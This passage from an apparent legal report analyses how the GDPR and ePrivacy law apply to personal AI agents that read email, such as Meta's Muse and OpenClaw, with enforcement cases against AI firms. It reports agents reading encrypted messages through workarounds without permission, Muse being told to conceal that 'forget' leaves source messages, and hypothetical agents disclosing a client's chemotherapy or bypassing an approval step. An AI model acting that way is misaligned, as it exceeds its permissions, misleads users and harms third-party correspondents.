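Three days before Muse reached the EU, the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) published the results of several weeks of talks with global technology companies. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) begins with agents that can open email and direct messages. The DPC says these agents get access "on an unprecedented scale" to what may be some of a person's most private data. It adds that people who write to an agent's user are likely to have no idea that the agent exists or that it might process their data.

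Several companies had planned to train their models on data that agents or similar tools extracted from private messages. The DPC says it has secured clear commitments that they will not do this. It says such training does not comply with the GDPR and is "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users". It will work to ensure that the companies keep their commitments and will take further regulatory action where necessary.

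The position on special category data (the sensitive data covered by Article 9) is less absolute. The DPC warns that connecting an agent to apps that hold data such as health data creates significant risks. Companies may not train on special category data "unless in full compliance with the GDPR". Several have committed not to use it, but talks on this and other issues continue. The DPC also reminds people that they can opt out of AI training and encourages them to read the companies' policies.

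Neither the DPC nor Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* names the companies. It is plausible, though unconfirmed, that Meta was one of them, because its terms for Muse fit the DPC's statement. According to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026), Meta excludes interactions that contain private messages, such as emails and Instagram direct messages, from training in the EU. It can train on other conversations with Muse unless the user turns off a setting that is on by default. The American launch text had mentioned only an opt-out.

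The form of the commitments is also unknown. In competition law, the European Commission can make a company's commitments legally binding, but the GDPR has no such procedure. If a company broke its promise, the DPC would have to prove that the training itself infringed the GDPR. The DPC has said publicly that such training is unlawful and would find it awkward to change its position, but a court could still disagree.

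More importantly for correspondents, the statement covers only training. It does not address whether an agent may read a friend's message to answer it, or keep an hourly profile of the friend. It also leaves unclear whether Muse's shared lessons count as training, since they may improve the product without changing the model. The DPC says it and the other European authorities will continue to assess other issues with agents. Until it reports on them, these questions have to be answered under the GDPR's general rules.

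### A legal basis for one email

If Anna, the hypothetical user, switches to a hosted agent for her private mail, the household exemption probably covers her but does not cover the provider. The provider is a controller for anything it does with the mail for its own purposes. It is arguably also a controller for the agent's memory, because it decided what the agent should record about people and how often. As a controller, it needs a legal basis for processing the friend's data as well as Anna's.

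Anna's agreement is not a legal basis for processing the friend's data, because consent under Article 6 must come from the person whose data it is. The contract basis also fails, because it requires a contract with the data subject, and the friend has none with the provider. This usually leaves legitimate interests as the legal basis.

The EDPB has dealt with a similar problem in payment services. An app that reads a customer's bank account also sees who sent the customer money. The EDPB's Guidelines 06/2020 call these people "silent parties" and accept legitimate interests as a basis for serving the customer, within the silent parties' reasonable expectations. The app may not reuse their data for other purposes unless legislation allows it. The guidelines apply to email only by analogy, but an email's sender is in much the same position as the payer.

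Suppose the friend asks to move Thursday's lunch because of a meeting at the bank about unpaid debts. Debts are private, but they are not on Article 9's list of sensitive data. The provider could use this one email in several ways, and each has to pass the three-step test for legitimate interests:

| Step | Find a new date and reply | Save the debts in a profile | Train a model |
|---|---|---|---|
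| Legitimate interest? | Yes, Anna wants help with her mail. | Probably, because Anna may want an assistant that remembers her friends. | Yes, a commercial interest can qualify. |
| Necessary? | Yes for this email and the calendar, but not for the whole mailbox. | Doubtful, since the agent can move the lunch without remembering the debts. | Doubtful, because the provider can train on other data. |
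| Does the friend's interest outweigh it? | Probably not, because the friend wanted an answer and the effect is small. | Probably, if the friend does not know and the note has no end date. | Yes, on the DPC's view. |

The profile is the hardest case. An agent that knows about the debts could avoid suggesting an expensive restaurant. But the friend was confiding in Anna, not in the company, which updates its notes every hour. Under recital 47, people's reasonable expectations count in the balancing, and few people expect a lunch email to end up in a file about their finances. The provider would have a better case if the agent saved such details only when Anna asked it to and deleted them after a few weeks.

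A business user may have more legal bases to rely on. If Anna works as an accountant, her contract with the self-employed carpenter can cover the data she needs for the carpenter's accounts, and tax law may require her to keep some of it. Neither basis covers everything the agent might do, because she could prepare the accounts without an agent, and neither covers data about the carpenter's customers or relatives. For that data, and for most of the agent's extra work, she has to apply the same three-step test.

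### Sensitive data in ordinary mail

If the friend gives the hospital scan as the reason instead of the debts, the provider can't rely on legitimate interests alone. It also needs an exception under Article 9, and none fits well. The friend has not given explicit consent. Another exception covers data that a person has "manifestly" made public, but writing to Anna about the scan does not make it public.

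The CJEU has interpreted this prohibition broadly. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of an official's partner can indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation, so Article 9 applies to the publication (case C-184/20). By the same reasoning, Muse's notes on dietary restrictions may be sensitive data, because a request for halal or kosher food can reveal someone's religion and a gluten-free diet can reveal an illness.

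In a 2023 judgment about Meta (C-252/21), the CJEU held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate the items at the time of collection, the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to the entire set. This is true even if only one item is sensitive and the company did not want it. A mailbox usually contains both kinds of data, so an agent that loads all of it could be acting unlawfully because of a single message about a medical scan.

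This reading may be too broad, because it would also threaten ordinary webmail services that index messages for search. The CJEU took a more practical approach in a case about search engines (C-136/17). It accepted that Article 9 applies to a search engine, but only within the operator's responsibilities, powers and capabilities, which in practice means when someone asks it to remove a link. A provider could argue that it likewise cannot screen every message in advance.

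The comparison with a search engine works better for an agent that finds a message when Anna asks for it than for one that writes a note about the friend's health. A search engine links to pages that others have published, whereas Muse creates new records from private messages, and its provider decides what those records should contain. The provider could instruct the agent not to save health details, even if the agent sometimes failed to recognise them.

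Businesses can sometimes rely on exceptions that consumer providers cannot. An employer may process sick leave records where employment law requires it, a clinic may process patients' data for treatment, and a law firm may process health data for a legal claim. The agent has to stay within the purpose of the exception, so an exception that covers a payslip does not cover an employee's remark about a relative's depression in the same email.

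In the Commission's version, the Digital Omnibus would add an exception for sensitive data that remains in an AI system or its training data despite efforts to avoid it. The controller would have to remove such data when it found it or, if removal took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the system's outputs. This exception would be hard to apply to an agent that deliberately keeps health notes.

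### Telling people who never signed up

Article 14 of the GDPR applies when a controller gets personal data from someone other than the data subject. Anna's provider gets the friend's data from Anna's mailbox, so it must tell the friend who it is, what it does with the data and why, where the data came from, and what rights the friend has. It must do so within a month, and no later than its first message to the friend if it uses the data to contact them.

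When a business receives an email directly from its author, Article 13 applies instead of Article 14. It requires the business to give the author much the same information when it collects the data. Anna the accountant could put this information in her engagement letter and email footer. Article 14 still applies to people the carpenter mentions.

The provider's best defence is the exception that applies when informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Muse had about 4 million users in October, according to TIME, and each may have hundreds of correspondents. Writing to all those correspondents would look like spam and would reveal to each that someone they know uses Muse. There is also an exception for professional secrecy, but it suits a lawyer or doctor better than a technology company.

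A provider that relies on disproportionate effort must still protect people's interests, for example by publishing the information. Instagram's privacy policy does something like this. Since December 2025, it has covered information that other people give Meta's AI about a user (Naidu, 2025, *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*). But someone without an Instagram account has no reason to read the policy. Woollacott reports that the DPC tells companies not to rely on hard-to-find notices and says that informing people afterwards does not make up for failing to inform them before processing.

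The effort argument also becomes weak once the agent writes to the friend. It would take almost no effort to end the reply with a note that an AI agent helped to write it and a link to an explanation. The friend would get this note only after the agent had read the first email, so it would not fully meet the DPC's standard, but it would at least let the friend decide what to put in the next email.

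In 2021 the DPC set a precedent when it fined WhatsApp €225 million, partly because the company had not properly informed non-users whose phone numbers it took from users' address books. WhatsApp has challenged the decision in court. Muse's notes on disputes and alliances reveal far more about a person than a phone number does.

### Objecting and asking for erasure

If the friend notices that line and wants the notes deleted, Article 21 lets people object on grounds relating to their particular situation when a controller relies on legitimate interests. The friend could explain that the notes mention debts and that a leak might harm a job application. The provider must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh the friend's interests. Making Anna's assistant slightly more helpful is unlikely to meet that test.

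The friend also has a right to erasure under Article 17 if the objection succeeds or the processing is unlawful. The provider normally has a month to respond. Meanwhile, the friend can demand that the provider restrict the data, which means storing it but not otherwise using it.

The provider first has to find the notes. If the friend gives only a name, searching millions of virtual machines would produce many wrong matches and intrude on their users' privacy. The friend can make the search much easier by giving an email address and naming Anna, but Anna may then learn of the request. The provider must also protect Anna's rights, so it might delete the profile but refuse to delete the original email, which is as much her correspondence as the friend's.

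Muse's "forget" function is for users, and TIME found that using it does not necessarily erase the message in which the user shared the information. The agent is instructed not to mention this. If the email also stays in the connected mailbox, the next hourly update could restore the deleted note. To honour an objection, the provider would need a lasting block on notes about this friend, and would have to keep the friend's name or address to enforce it.

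The settings that control training have the same limitation. The DPC reminds people of their right to opt out, but Anna controls the setting. The friend can object to the company, but may never know which company it is without a notice under Article 14.

### The confidentiality of communications

The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 also protects the friend's message, alongside data protection law. It requires member states to keep electronic communications confidential. Under Article 5(1), nobody except the users of a service may listen to, store or otherwise intercept their communications without "the consent of the users concerned", unless the law authorises it. Since the end of 2020, this rule has covered webmail and messaging apps as well as traditional phone services.

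The plural "users" suggests that both Anna and the friend must consent. If agents needed consent from both, almost every agent that reads mail would break the rule. The usual answer is that the directive protects a message only until it reaches the recipient, who can then show it to anyone, including an assistant. This answer has support in one of the directive's recitals, under which the transmission of an email ends when the recipient collects it from the server.

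The answer is less certain for mail that remains on a server. Germany's Constitutional Court held in 2009 that the constitutional secrecy of telecommunications still protects such emails, although that case concerned seizure by the state. In the UK, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 also protects messages stored in a telecommunications system after delivery. It is uncertain whether an agent that logs in with the recipient's permission "intercepts" anything under either country's law. The case is weaker for a company that scans messages on its own service before the recipient opens them than for an agent that Anna asks to look for one message.

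Article 5(3) of the directive requires the user's consent before anyone reads information stored on their phone or computer, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. *Meta launches Muse in the EU* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation that found Muse agents using technical workarounds to read encrypted messages in apps such as Signal without explicit permission. If this happened on a European user's device, the provider would struggle to show consent. The rule would not require consent from the friend the user was messaging, even though that friend had picked an encrypted app to keep the conversation private.

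The one-stop shop does not apply to the ePrivacy rules. Each country enforces its own version, in some cases through its telecoms regulator. This has allowed the French data protection authority to fine large technology companies over cookies several times without waiting for the DPC. An authority that found the DPC too lenient on agents could try the same, but only for the parts of an agent's work that the ePrivacy rules cover.

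### How far a regulator can reach

A regulator can contact the company that hosts Muse about the agent. OpenClaw, which the Dutch authority warned against, is self-hosted, so a regulator has to deal with many separate users, most of them unknown to it.

| | Hosted agent, such as Muse | Self-hosted agent, such as OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes GDPR duties? | The provider, and any business that uses the agent | Each business that uses the agent, and the model provider for its own part |
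| Who can change a default setting? | The provider, for all users at once | The developers in a new version, but each user has to install it |
| Who answers a correspondent's request? | The provider or the business user | The business user, while a private user is usually exempt |
| Can a regulator inspect the agent's memory? | Yes, through the provider, unless only the user has the key | Only by finding the individual computer |
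| What would a ban achieve? | It could end the service in the EU | Existing copies would keep running |

The DPC's talks with a few companies apparently changed those companies' training plans for all European users of their agents. The Dutch authority could only advise users to keep OpenClaw away from sensitive data, and it cannot tell how many followed that advice.

However, a provider's central position also creates much of the risk. If Anna hosts her own agent, its notes about her friends stay on her laptop, apart from what she sends to outside services. The provider of a hosted agent stores notes from millions of users, so a single break-in or change of policy could affect far more people. Users may also misunderstand the permissions they give. Hutchinson mentions a user whose Muse sold belongings on Facebook Marketplace and arranged for the buyer to collect them from the user's home.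 The user had not fully realised that the permissions allowed this.

If a self-hosted agent calls an outside model whose provider has its European headquarters in Ireland, the DPC can ask the provider what it does with the messages it receives. But the provider sees only the text of each call, and the profiles stay in files on the user's computer. A ready-made OpenClaw service sold by a small company is easier to regulate than a self-hosted agent, because the company runs the agent on its own systems and is subject to the GDPR like any other provider.

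Meta's planned confidential version would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds. This would protect the friend's data from Meta's staff and many attackers, but Meta could no longer search the notes if the friend asked for a copy or erasure. Article 11 of the GDPR releases a controller from most such requests if it can show that it cannot identify the person in its data. The DPC could still examine the software and order Meta to change what Muse records in future. For existing notes, the friend would have to ask Anna, who would hold the key.

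## What earlier AI enforcement shows

The Irish commitments came out of talks, without a sanction. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of a European data protection authority fining or banning a personal agent, although a small national decision could have gone unnoticed. The nearest official actions are the Dutch warning about OpenClaw and the Irish statement, and neither is binding. Woollacott reports that the Irish regulator expects more cases involving agents.

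For now, the best evidence of how regulators would treat an agent comes from cases about other kinds of AI. Many of these cases are Italian, because Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has acted against several chatbots since 2023.

### ChatGPT in Italy

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended the service there. On April 11 the Garante set conditions for lifting the ban, and ChatGPT returned at the end of the month. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced an age check.

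The headline about ChatGPT's return in the Garante's *Press Room* mentions new rights for "users and non-users". The non-users matter most for agents. ChatGPT's training material could include their data even if they had never used the service, so they are in much the same position as Anna's friend.

The fine came much later. In November 2024 the Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) lists five charges, most of which could also arise with an agent:

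| Charge against OpenAI | GDPR articles | The same issue with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| It did not report the March 2023 breach to the Garante | 33 | A provider or business has the same duty if it is the controller of leaked messages |
| It could not show that it had identified a legal basis before training its models | 5(2) and 6 | A provider needs a legal basis for notes about correspondents before the agent writes the first one |
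| Its privacy information was inadequate | 5(1)(a), 12 and 13 | Correspondents are usually covered by Article 14, which is harder to meet |
| It had no system for checking users' ages | 24 and 25(1) | This concerns users, and does little for correspondents |
| It did not run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023 | 83(5)(e) | Ignoring an order about an agent would be a separate ground for a fine |

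On March 18, 2026, the court annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. OpenAI had no office in the EU when it launched ChatGPT in 2022, so any national authority could act against it. The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024, but about three weeks later the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment and so became the lead authority.

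The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision exists. The Garante argued that the opinion applied only to continuing infringements, and that OpenAI's were already complete. The court replied that, on that reading, a judge would have to examine the merits just to find out which authority was responsible. It added that other national authorities had handed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

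PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains that the court examined only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds. It did not decide whether the training was lawful or whether OpenAI should have reported the breach. Those questions are now in principle for the Irish regulator. Cross-Border Data Forum incorrectly wrote that the ruling overturned the substance of the Garante's decision, in a piece published the day after the ruling and before the court had released its reasons. There seem to be no public reports of an appeal by the Garante.

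A start-up that offers an agent in Europe from an office in California is in the same position as OpenAI in 2022. It could face proceedings in several countries at once, and could move them all to one regulator by opening a real European headquarters before any of them ended. If Anna's hypothetical accounting firm operates in one country and its agent leaks local clients' data, that country's regulator is responsible for the case throughout, and the firm cannot move it elsewhere.

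### Replika and Character.AI

Replika is a chatbot that users can treat as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. The Garante blocked it in February 2023 and fined its American developer, Luka, €5 million in April 2025. According to the Garante's press release *AI* (2025), Luka had not identified a legal basis for what it did with people's data, and its privacy policy was inadequate. Luka also had no age check, although it said minors could not use the service, and the check it added later still had flaws. datepersonale.md's *Administrative fine of 5 million euros* lists the provisions infringed as Articles 5, 6, 12, 13, 24 and 25.

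The Garante also ordered Luka to comply and opened a second investigation, into how the company trained its model. Luka's appeal was pending in May 2025, and its outcome does not appear to be public.

The finding on legal bases applies directly to hosted agents. Luka had to have a legal basis for each operation on the day the Garante blocked the app, and could not supply one afterwards. A company that launched an agent before working out its legal basis for keeping notes about users' friends would be making the same mistake. But the published findings are about Replika's users, who chose to confide in it, and contain little about the people those users described to the chatbot.

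A smaller Italian fine is closer on that point. On July 3, 2026, the Garante fined Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people chat with invented characters, €158,000. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Character Technologies EUR 158'000 and ordered compliance measures* (2026) lists Articles 14 and 35 among the provisions infringed. Article 14 covers informing people whose data comes from someone else, and Article 35 covers carrying out a DPIA. Both duties are obvious weak points for an agent that reads mail. Fines can vary widely, since Luka's was more than thirty times as large for partly similar failings.

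### The DeepSeek ban

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. On January 28 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked it how it handled personal data. DeepSeek answered the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, that the GDPR did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores. On January 30 the Garante banned the company from processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect.

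The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) rejects DeepSeek's argument about the market, because people in Italy could still use the website and existing accounts still worked. Under Article 3(2)(a), the GDPR applies to a company outside the EU that offers services to people in it. The Garante found that DeepSeek had infringed the rules on legal bases (Article 6), informing people (12 to 14), appointing an EU representative (27), cooperating with regulators (31) and security (32), as well as people's rights over their data. DeepSeek's privacy policy was available only in English, and the company stored the data in China.

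The ban worked only in part. Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, reported that people who already had the app could keep using it and that the website remained available. Cross-Border Data Forum wrote in March 2026 that the ban continued and had effectively excluded DeepSeek from the Italian market. A decision by Italy's competition authority, the AGCM (2025), suggests that this is overstated, because it describes DeepSeek's web chat as accessible from Italy. In that case, which was about false answers, DeepSeek promised warnings in Italian and terms of use that would appear in Italian for visitors with an Italian internet address. The AGCM approved these changes in December 2025, almost a year after the ban.

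A ban on an agent's model provider would have similar gaps. App stores can stop distributing an app, but a self-hosted agent calls the model directly over the internet. The order covers DeepSeek's own service, so it does not stop anyone from downloading a DeepSeek model and running it on a laptop.

The order's wording also protects people in Italy whether or not they use DeepSeek. If Anna lived in Vienna and her agent sent DeepSeek an email from a friend in Rome, the company would arguably breach the order by processing it, though the Garante would have no practical way to find out.

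### Clearview AI and the problem of collecting fines

Clearview AI is an American company that copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells a search engine for them, mainly to the police. In February 2022 the Garante fined it €20 million, banned further collection in Italy and ordered it to erase the data of people there. The Garante found that Clearview had breached the basic principles in Article 5, the rules on legal bases and sensitive data (Articles 6 and 9), the duties to inform people and give them access (Articles 12 to 15), and the duty to appoint a representative (Article 27).

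Greece and France also fined Clearview €20 million each in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was complying with the first decision. The Dutch authority announced a €30.5 million fine in September 2024, which brought the EU total to almost €96 million. As far as is publicly known, Clearview has not paid any of these fines.

In the UK, the ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement bodies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that UK data protection law can apply to Clearview and sent the case back.

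A regulator can normally collect an unpaid fine by seizing bank accounts or other property. Clearview has no office in the EU and apparently no significant property there, and American courts do not usually collect penalties for foreign governments. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that earlier fines had not changed Clearview's conduct and that it would examine whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible.

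Of these cases, Clearview's is the most similar to an agent's effect on correspondents, because the people in its database had no relationship with the company and mostly did not know about it. The decisions confirm that such people are fully protected, and that a company cannot use their sensitive data merely because it was easy to obtain. But an agent's provider has a better argument for legitimate interests than Clearview had, at least for answering a message. The agent reads messages that people sent to its user, whereas Clearview collected photographs of strangers to sell searches.

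The Garante used a similar approach in July 2026 against Lusha, a Boston company that sells business contact details, fining it €2 million and ordering it to erase every Italian record. PPC Land's *Lusha faces 60-day deadline to erase every Italian contact it holds* (2026) reports that the Garante's authority over Lusha, which has no European office, depended solely on the product's weekly refresh of each contact card.

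This is probably because Article 3(2)(b) applies the GDPR to companies outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people inside it, and regular updates look more like monitoring than a one-off copy does. If that reasoning holds, it could apply to an agent available only in the United States. Muse updates its pages about people every hour, and some of those people will be Europeans who write to American users. A court might still find that recording a new phone number or a note about a dinner is not enough to count as monitoring behaviour.

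Regulators can also fine the local customer. In 2021 the Swedish authority fined the country's police SEK 2.5 million for using Clearview, under the separate law for criminal investigations. In May 2026 the Garante fined a small Italian consultancy, FeGi M&A Services, €1,000 after a promotional call to someone whose number it had obtained through Lusha's browser plug-in. Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 3219* (2026) lists the provisions infringed as Articles 5(1)(a) and 14. If Anna's agent used a skill to look up a stranger's number and she then called that number for work, she could be in FeGi's position, even though she didn't choose the source.

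### A Spanish warning before launch

All of these sanctions came after the companies had processed the data. In September 2026, however, the AEPD sent a warning to a company that had told its staff about an AI tool but had not yet switched it on. The company planned to use the tool to analyse CVs, score applicants and possibly rank them, for both new jobs and internal moves.

The AEPD's *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA en el análisis* (2026) accepts that such tools can make recruitment more efficient. But the company must assess the risks to applicants and employees, carry out a DPIA first if the risk could be high, and clearly explain the tool's role in the evaluation. The AEPD did not ban the tool or fine anyone. Unlike the Dutch statement on OpenClaw, the warning was addressed to a specific recipient about a specific plan, as Article 58(2)(a) requires.

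Such a warning takes the regulator little effort, and it could be appropriate when a firm plans to connect an agent to its staff's mailboxes. An agent can also become a CV-screening tool without the firm starting a separate project to build one. If a manager asks it which of this week's applicants look promising, it will read their CVs and rank them.

This approach works only if the regulator hears about the plan. A company that introduces a recruitment system usually buys it from a supplier and announces it to staff, but an employee can install an agent in a few minutes without telling anyone.

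### No fine without fault

Two CJEU judgments of December 5, 2023 determine when an authority may fine a company. The first is about Deutsche Wohnen (C-807/21), a large German landlord that kept tenants' data in an archive with no way of deleting what it no longer needed. The Berlin authority fined it about €14.5 million. A Berlin court stopped the case because German law required the authority to identify a person in the company who was at fault, and it had not done so.

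The CJEU held that an authority can fine the company directly without identifying such a person, but only if the infringement was intentional or negligent. A company meets that condition if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, even if it did not realise that it was breaching the GDPR.

In the Lithuanian Covid app case (C-683/21), the authority fined the public health centre NVSC €12,000 and the app's developer €3,000. NVSC objected that it had never signed a contract for the app or approved its release. The CJEU repeated that a fine requires fault. It also held that an authority may not fine a controller for its processor's acts if the processor acted for its own purposes, departed from the arrangements the controller had set, or processed the data in a way the controller cannot reasonably be thought to have agreed to.

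The fault requirement has already affected a much larger case. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court set aside Amazon's €746 million fine for its advertising practices and, according to CMS's *Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026), returned the case to the regulator. Cross-Border Data Forum reports that the court largely agreed that Amazon had infringed the GDPR but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. A regulator that fines a company over its agent will therefore have to show what the company did wrong, as well as what the agent did.

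### When nobody told the agent to do it

In a hypothetical case, Anna's firm asks its official agent to chase unpaid invoices. The agent finds an email in which a client says their payment is late because they are having chemotherapy. It then mentions the treatment in a reminder to the client's business partner. Nobody at the firm asked it to disclose this or would have agreed to it.

The disclosure infringes the GDPR, and the firm is the controller. Software cannot intend anything in the legal sense, and none of the firm's employees intended the disclosure, so a fine depends on whether the firm was negligent.

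The firm would argue that nobody could have foreseen this particular email, and that argument has some academic support. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out that legal responsibility for a human agent or a machine depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions someone took. They think holding firms responsible on this basis may become increasingly unworkable, because an agent chooses how to reach its goal and gives no reliable explanation of its choices.

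In this case, however, the regulator would not have to show that the firm could have predicted the email. It could point to people's decisions, such as letting the agent read the whole mailbox and dropping the approval step for reminders. Published warnings since February 2026 have described agents that disclose private information, so this type of accident was foreseeable. An Italian fine also suggests that a mistake is a poor defence. In February 2026, the Garante fined the training company Lex Iuris €15,000 after it accidentally moved email addresses to a marketing list and sent them advertising. Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 3090* (2026) notes that the Garante also objected to how the company had handled people's rights, so the mistake was not the only reason for the fine.

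The outcome could be different if the firm had kept the approval step, enforced it with ordinary software and tested it, and the agent had got around it through a flaw that nobody knew about. The firm might then not have been negligent, in which case the authority could not fine it. Under the two judgments, only fines require fault, so the authority could still order the firm to restrict the agent or switch it off, which may be more useful to the client than a fine.

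If another company hosts the agent, the firm might try to use the exceptions from the Lithuanian case. The firm can't claim that the agent had "its own purposes", because the agent can't be a processor, though the hosting company can. If that company made the agent copy client data to improve its own product without the firm's agreement, the firm has a good defence, and the hosting company is responsible as a controller.

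Liability is harder to determine if the hosting company did nothing for its own purposes and the agent chose a bad step. The firm could argue that it never agreed to a disclosure of health data. But it bought a product designed to choose steps without asking, and it would be difficult for the firm to accept that flexibility only when the result is good. Its defence would be stronger if the hosting company had promised a specific limit in the contract, such as no emails to new recipients, and failed to enforce it. The CJEU has not decided such a case.

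Other laws can be stricter than the GDPR, under which a business could avoid a fine by proving that it had been careful. Ashurst's *Data Bytes 65* (2026) summarises consumer law guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, under which a business is responsible for whatever its agent does when dealing with consumers.

### Russmedia and platforms where agents publish

In August 2018 an unknown person posted an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace run by Russmedia. The advertisement falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. The woman sued for compensation, and Russmedia relied on the EU rule that protects hosting services from liability for users' content they do not know about.

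In December 2025 the CJEU held that Russmedia and whoever posted the advertisement were joint controllers of the data in it (C-492/23). Russmedia was a controller because it decided how advertisements appeared, allowed people to post them anonymously, and reserved the right in its terms to use the content for its own commercial purposes. Before publishing, such a marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, it must refuse to publish unless the person described has explicitly consented or another exception applies. It must also take security measures against copying, and the hosting rule does not release it from any of these duties.

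The judgment is most relevant to sites where agents post. If Anna's agent published a friend's medical news on a site like Moltbook, the operator could be a joint controller of the post. It would then have had to check the post before publication, so removing it quickly afterwards would not be enough. The operator would have to recognise health data in a casual sentence and find out whether the friend had agreed, while thousands of other agents were posting. An operator that claimed no rights over the posts and made no money from them could argue that it was unlike Russmedia. The court did not say how many of Russmedia's features a site must share for the judgment to apply.

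A skill marketplace such as ClawHub is further from the facts of Russmedia. The judgment covers personal data in what the marketplace publishes, and most skills contain none. If an author uploaded a skill with real patients' records as examples, the operator might have to block it. But a skill that steals messages after installation contains no personal data when its author uploads it. The theft happens on the user's computer, and the marketplace never publishes the stolen messages. Extending Russmedia to such skills would turn a duty to check content into a duty to check software, which is closer to what the Cyber Resilience Act does.

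The judgment changes less for the provider of a hosted agent. It mainly weakens the possible defence that the provider only hosts the agent's notes about users' friends.

### Which targets a regulator can reach

| Target | Is it within reach? | Most likely measure | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large provider with an EU headquarters | Yes, mainly through the lead authority | Negotiated changes, an order or a large fine | Years of litigation |
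| Provider with no EU office | On paper | A ban and a fine | Nothing to seize |
| Small firm that uses an agent | Yes, through its national authority | An order, a reprimand or a fine of a few thousand euros | The authority has to learn about the agent |
| Volunteer developer | Usually not, since the developer is probably not a controller | A public warning about the software | No duties under the GDPR for users' data |
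| Private user | Only outside the household exemption | A reprimand or a small fine | The exemption, and the lack of a complaint |

Large providers face the largest fines, but often not for years. PPC Land cites a September 2025 statement by noyb, an Austrian privacy group, that Ireland had collected only 0.6 percent of the fines it had imposed on big technology companies. Most of the rest was before the courts. noyb often opposes the Irish regulator, and fines under appeal may still be collected. Even so, a provider deciding today what its agent should remember can expect any fine to arrive several product generations later. By contrast, the 2023 ban on ChatGPT led to changes in the product within a month.

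A small firm is much easier to fine. It has an address and a bank account in the country, and a lawsuit would cost more than the fine. FeGi's €1,000 is typical for a small firm. But the small firm also has the least influence over how agents work. Fining it does nothing to change the default settings that made the accident likely, though it may persuade other firms to restrict their agents. Any given firm is also unlikely to pay a fine. According to EDPB figures cited by PPC Land, only 1.3 percent of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in one. In 2025 Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases and issued two fines, totalling €47,000.

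In the earlier cases, OpenAI, Luka, DeepSeek, Clearview and Lusha all ran a service and held the data themselves. None of the cases involves a volunteer who gave away software and received no data, so an authority that wanted to fine OpenClaw's contributors would have no comparable precedent.

Regulators occasionally fine private individuals. In July 2021 the AEPD fined one person €1,500 for publishing someone else's data on a website. That data was publicly visible, so somebody could complain about it, but a friend whose hospital scan is stored in the notes of Anna's agent has no evidence to show a regulator.

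## Whether the law can limit what an agent does on its own

Suppose Anna lets out a flat as a business, and 80 people email her about it. She tells her agent to find a good tenant. Before she has opened any of the emails, the agent has ranked the applicants, invited ten to a viewing and rejected the other 70. It rejected one of them, a self-employed translator who could easily afford the rent, because it mistook a quarterly income for a yearly one.

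Commercial letting falls outside the household exemption, so Anna is a controller. Most of her duties under the GDPR leave her to decide how much the agent may do alone, but Article 22 limits what software may decide about people without human involvement.

### A refused applicant

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This includes decisions based on profiling, which means automatically evaluating a person, for example to predict whether they will pay their rent.

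The CJEU's main judgment on the rule concerns SCHUFA (C-634/21), a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA would not disclose how it had weighted OQ's data. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender had the final say. If only the lender's refusal counted, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender would be unable to. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so Anna has to comply even if none of the 70 applicants complains.

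The refusals that Anna's agent sent are plainly decisions. After SCHUFA, it would make little difference if the agent had only ranked the applicants and Anna had invited the top ten without looking at the rest, because the ranking would still have settled the outcome for the other 70. Clicking "approve all" would not count as meaningful human review, because 2018 guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and found that staff had played little more than a symbolic part in those decisions.

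It is less certain that losing one flat is significant enough for Article 22 to apply. The GDPR's recitals mention online credit applications and recruitment, but not housing. Anna could say that the translator can apply elsewhere and that she owes nobody a viewing. But Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) was about the refusal of a phone contract for €10 a month, and the CJEU answered the questions on the basis that this refusal was an automated decision under Article 22. A home matters far more than a phone contract, especially where flats are scarce.

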